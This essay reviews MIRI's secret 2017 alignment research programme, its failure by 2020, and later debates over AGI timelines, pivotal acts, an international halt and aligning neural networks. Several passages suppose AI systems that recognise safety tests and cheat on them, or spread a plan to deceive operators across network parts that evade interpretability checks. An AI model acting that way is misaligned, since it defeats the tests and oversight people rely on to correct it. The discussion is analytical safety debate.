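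MIRI came to rely more on one large funder. Open Philanthropy provided about a fifth of what MIRI raised in 2017 and, based on figures in MIRI (2020), about two thirds of what it had received in 2020 by December. Secrecy may have put off smaller donors, as Soares had predicted. But the change could also be because the cryptocurrency boom had increased the 2017 total with unusual gifts, and because MIRI held no formal winter fundraiser in 2020.

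### Growth after 2017

Soares had promised to work on one drawback, the difficulty of recruiting, and MIRI came close to its December 2017 goal of hiring around ten new research staff in two years. A summer of trials for software engineers in 2017 had led to one hire, and by November 2018 MIRI had added only two researchers towards the ten. A year later MIRI (2019) counted eight, with a ninth due in February 2020. The ninth would bring the research team to 20, above the size at which MIRI had once planned to stop growing.

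Most of the hires came through workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which were free to participants and lasted four and a half days each. MIRI ran eight of them in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. The workshops let MIRI get to know engineers who could not judge the institute by its recent papers.

Spending grew much faster than MIRI had planned.

| Year | Forecast in December 2017 | Forecast late in the preceding year | Spending MIRI reported |
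|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | about $3.5 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | $4.8 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | none | $6.8 million | slightly above $7.4 million |

By 2018 MIRI was spending what it had expected to spend in 2019, largely because donations in 2017 allowed it to recruit more widely. The $4.8 million forecast for 2019 left out the cost of moving to new offices, so it is not exactly comparable with actual spending that year. The overrun in 2020 came mostly from relocating staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2020 the annual budget was about three and a half times its 2017 level. These figures cover the whole institute. MIRI did not publish a separate total for the new research, but it described that research as its largest focus over the period. A shortage of money or people is therefore unlikely to explain the programme's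 failure.

### From steady progress to failure

The first, mild sign of trouble came in the December 2019 fundraising post, in which MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress that year had been slower than expected but steady. He felt a little less confused each week. He described a typical advance as noticing that order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "less than or equal to", was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which then simplified the team's theoretical frameworks. He had hoped that enough of these advances would provide a platform for exciting results on the core problems of alignment. He was disappointed at how much time had gone into the platform, but still expected such results "reasonably soon".

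In hindsight, this report shows how hard the programme was to assess, even for the person running it. MIRI had chosen to judge progress by whether its researchers were becoming less confused, and by that measure things were going well, but there was little to point to by the measure most outsiders would have used. Soares gave weight to both measures and expected progress on the second to catch up with the first. He correctly observed that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, so he could not learn much from a quiet year. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

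Twelve months later, the leadership had lost confidence in the programme. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was concern about timelines, which had also helped to start the programme in 2017. Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked, and that a field working to a deadline does better to drop a slow project and look for another.

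Some staff left for other jobs, some moved to different experiments, and some tried to rescue the original research. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. The verdict applied only to the research directions that began in 2017. MIRI had kept publishing some of its mathematical work, and in 2020 it was especially pleased with two new frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and the infra-Bayesianism of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from other people, apparently regardless of how close they were to the failed project.

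Soares named three possible causes of the failure but did not know which was responsible: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently too hard, or the theory might be wrong. The cause matters a great deal to anyone else considering a search for an alternative to gradient descent, because poor execution would be a reason for a better team to try again, while a flawed theory would be a reason to stay away. The announcement did not include the technical details a reader would need to tell which explanation was right. When Soares described the drawbacks of secrecy in 2018, he was mostly thinking of successes that others would hear about late. Secrecy also limited what other researchers could learn from this failure, since they knew it had happened but not what to avoid.

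## Where critics disagreed and what later events show

Critics could dispute the assumptions behind MIRI's private research without seeing it. They argued that AGI was further away than MIRI thought, that no single project should decide on its own to end the acute risk period, and that developers could align neural networks they had not designed to be understood.

### Timelines and incentives

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier, wrote an essay calling short timelines a scam. Taylor mainly argued that projects promising results soon raise more money than projects that don't, so the forecasts people hear about will tend to be too early. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Fear of a rival can also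 attract funding, and Taylor compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead that helped the US Air Force justify building more nuclear weapons.

Taylor had heard similar reasoning from people worried about AI risk. They said that someone careless would soon build AGI, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this might describe some people but was not a fair summary of MIRI. The reply seems right about building AGI, which MIRI was not trying to do, but the complaint about privacy fits MIRI better.

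Taylor's argument also weakens MIRI's evidence from April 2017, most of which concerned money and talent moving into AI. If exaggerated forecasts attract investment, investment is weak evidence of how close AGI is, although it can still bring AGI closer.

Other readers thought people had incentives to predict long timelines as well as short ones. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticized were professors, not executives. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities gain from claiming that a technology is dangerous and needs their guidance. Several of the field's best-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had said publicly that AGI was a long way off. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to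 play down expectations.

The MIRI employee added that people easily mistake planning for prediction. Someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease may sensibly go to a lot of trouble over it, and someone who spends most of their effort on ten-year scenarios may still think AGI will probably take longer. This matches MIRI's position in 2017. On secrecy, the employee argued that a researcher who expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together well would speed it up by explaining why. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, publishing one's probabilities and saying how much they depend on arguments one won't share. MIRI had done neither in 2017, and either would have made its claim easier to check.

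Taylor also had technical doubts. In the comments, Taylor defended a draft forecasting model that compared human-level AI with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. The model gave a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. Taylor argued that acting strategically in the world for a month is much harder to learn than a single game. One critic put the probability nearer 50%. This difference in difficulty is the weak point of MIRI's AlphaGo argument, and it deserved more attention than the question of who was profiting from hype.

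Since then, AI has improved much faster than Taylor's essay suggested it would. MIRI's own timelines have also shortened. In 2017 its staff thought it fairly likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years.

Forecasts are also hard to compare because people mean different things by AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory, three to six years after that,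 or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. The MIRI researchers' median of about 2032 is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI but within his range for full AGI.

A forecaster can be shown to be wrong only after agreeing on a definition of AGI. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029. Even if they are right, Taylor's claim about incentives could still be true, because biased forecasters are sometimes correct. Testing that claim would require comparing many forecasts with their outcomes to see whether people's errors tend to serve their own interests.

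### Should one project end the danger?

In its December 2017 appeal, MIRI gave no example of a pivotal act, the action that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky gave one in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. An AGI could burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had criticized this kind of plan two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He objected to the idea that the first team with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by hacking rivals or sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware. Critch argued that merely intending to do this causes harm long before anyone has an AGI. The team has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other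 institutions will not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rival laboratories hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder to build AGI first. If the team does build AGI, it will feel pressure to act quickly, before anyone can stop it.

Critch also thought the argument for such an act had a gap. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that an unsafe project would probably do so eventually if the world let every project continue, but he did not think it followed that the first AGI team has to stop the others itself. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. Critch was willing for humanity to develop ways of disabling computer hardware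 in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers planning it.

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, without any single decisive step, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He also found it odd to imagine a laboratory gaining overwhelming power and using it only to restrict powerful computers, since the same power would let it dictate a new world order and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He argued that preferring this route to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence that policy work would fail, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

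In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested a way that many institutions could share the job. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it. Yudkowsky replied that this was frightening too, and sounded less so only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

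He had a point. In the same discussion, an engineer with a career in hardware and software systems considered how to protect the detector from hackers, using separate machines to inspect the traffic, encrypted alarms and a human check before any action. The engineer concluded that even without being hacked, the system could fail to recognise a rogue AI, or raise a false alarm about a computer in another country and attack it.

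Another defender of MIRI's view was open to a shared process if it proved the best option, but worried that the extra steps and participants would hide flaws in a plan and slow it down. Delay can make a project less likely to cause a disaster itself while making a disaster more likely overall. The commenter compared this to US regulators restricting COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. If a careful project has only a short lead, each added layer of approval shortens it.

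Much of this dispute is about how hard it is to persuade governments. One commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they expect institutions not to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another wrote that a group with more technical ability needs less political ability, and vice versa. In 2017 MIRI had very little hope of political success, so it bet on technical success, a bet that looked much worse after its research programme failed.

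### From an aligned AGI to an international halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting its older research on a small scale and explaining to others why it was so pessimistic. Then ChatGPT made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. In a March 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and for a week the article was the most visited page on TIME's site. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

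In January 2024 Bourgon, now chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they lacked the political will for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop AGI from spreading, because such an agreement was so obviously difficult. Since then it had lost hope in a timely technical solution, and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other known plan was even less likely to work.

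MIRI still aimed to end the acute risk period, which was step 3 of the 2017 picture, and Bourgon wrote of a possible "megaproject" to do so. But governments would now have to end it without an AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter minds. In 2017 MIRI had expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the acute risk period. The new plan required a halt long enough to reverse that order, which could take decades.

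One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. They thought rigorous technical arguments aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Critch's prediction held up fairly well. He had said that surprising capabilities would bring outsiders into the effort to control AI, and less than two years later MIRI reported being pleasantly surprised by how outsiders had reacted. But interest from senators is far from an enforced halt. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to MIRI's own proposal, since a treaty that stops AGI needs someone to monitor computers and a way to deal with countries that refuse.

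MIRI now has a technical governance team working on those questions. In September 2025 it published a draft treaty alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that became a bestseller, and it later expanded the draft into a proposed international agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 budget, but most of its work was now communications and policy, with only a little technical alignment research. For 2026 it planned to write less new material and do more to help others who were raising the alarm. Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced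 their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

People disagree about whether the new plan contradicts the old pessimism. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argued that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because weaker and weaker groups will become able to do it. The LessWrong writer lc, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, thinks this was probably wrong and quotes the later book against it. Training the most advanced models has become more expensive and depends on a supply chain that employs hundreds of thousands of people, so determined governments could stop it for much longer than two years. A commenter replied that *AGI Ruin* had allowed for delay but held that only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software could remove the time limit. On that reading, governments would have to restrict research as well as large computers,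 and research is much harder to monitor.

By December 2026 no international halt was in force, and no laboratory had an AGI it could use to attempt a pivotal act. A halt that the major powers signed and kept for several years would show that MIRI had been too pessimistic about politics in 2017. Christiano's view would be much better supported if AI systems became far more capable than people and many small improvements still reduced the danger, though if he is wrong, there may be no survivors to observe it.

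### Aligning systems that nobody designed to be understood

In 2017, MIRI expected that developers who built an opaque AGI would need years to align it afterwards. MIRI never found the more understandable alternative it was looking for. The most capable AI systems are still neural networks, so a great deal now depends on whether people can align them.

Christiano thinks they might. He accepts that developers have to succeed the first time an AI is powerful enough to take over, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. They can study alignment failures on a small scale, and they can set standards for understanding networks and test whether they meet them. A network's intelligence can also rise gradually, with developers continuing to train it as it improves and using earlier systems to help with the research. Soares had compared training to evolution to argue that training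 produces goals nobody intended. Christiano doubts the comparison because developers can choose what to reward, as animal breeders do, whereas evolution was not aimed at making humans friendly. He suspects that humans carefully bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would have those traits, at least up to a level of ability well beyond today's.

MIRI's own failures are weak evidence that trained networks are hard to align. It tried and failed to find a mathematical formula for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI, but Christiano pointed out that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Similarly, its failure to replace gradient descent shows only that one small group did not find an alternative in a few years.

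Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book in *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that AI had changed completely since Yudkowsky's early writing while MIRI's story had stayed the same. Today's systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was speaking for himself, replied that the type of AI had never been crucial to the argument. He said alignment would be hard even if engineers understood every part of the machine, and is harder still with networks that developers grow instead of building. That is consistent with what MIRI wrote in 2017, but it means MIRI will treat success with current networks as evidence only if it is very impressive, because MIRI's prediction is about much more powerful networks.

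In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc compared Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply with the AI systems of 2026 and judged that Christiano's predictions had held up better. As Christiano expected, developers train models on many short tasks, and people then work closely with them on larger projects. Models generally accept new instructions halfway through a job and do not try to stop people from changing their minds. The sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky warned about has not happened. lc argues that developers therefore do not need methods that worked on an old, weak model to work on a very powerful one, provided that they can handle the much smaller step from each version to the next.

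Commenters disputed both the score and its importance. One thought Christiano was ahead but not by much, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff as he had defined it. Another pointed out that danger need not grow smoothly just because capability does. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, might pass every safety test until one could recognise the tests and cheat on them, even though the step to that model looked no bigger than the others. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI is helping enough with alignment. One said automated research had already produced stronger results in safety than in capabilities, while another thought models were still poor at the conceptual work that matters most.

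A lot depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about it and mostly ignorant of the state of the field, though Christiano agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too hopeful. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc wrote that researchers now understood a little more about what happens inside a network. lc expected their understanding to improve quickly, partly because AI companies now train models to help with the work, but left open whether it would improve enough.

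Any progress here helps people who want to align a network after training it. But under MIRI's step 7b, developers would have to know how the network's parts interact as well as what each part does. If an AI had a plan to deceive its operators, the plan could be spread over many parts that each do an ordinary job, and developers who understood each part separately could still miss it.

One of lc's commenters had read Anthropic's safety reports on its Claude models and thought the trend was going the wrong way, with the reports giving less and less reason for confidence that the models were aligned. Anthropic's checks for hidden goals rely heavily on the models being too weak to conceal those goals, and the commenter thought this was becoming less safe to assume. lc had not read the reports but found the criticism very plausible. If the criticism is right, researchers are learning more about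 the insides of networks while some of their other checks become less reliable, and nobody knows which change is happening faster.

Yudkowsky did make one testable forecast. In September 2022 he set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand some useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. A "yes" would count against his pessimism about interpretability, but an AGI developer would need to understand far more than one unfamiliar pattern. A more informative test would be for one team to repeatedly plant hidden goals in the most capable models and see whether another team, given no hints, kept finding them as the models improved. Even consistent success would not rule out an AI clever enough to hide a goal from both teams.

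MIRI's forecast of a multi-year delay is harder to test than any of this, because it was about how long developers would need if they waited until they understood their systems. Companies have instead released one model after another without being able to explain in detail how they work, so nobody has found out how long it would take to reach that understanding.
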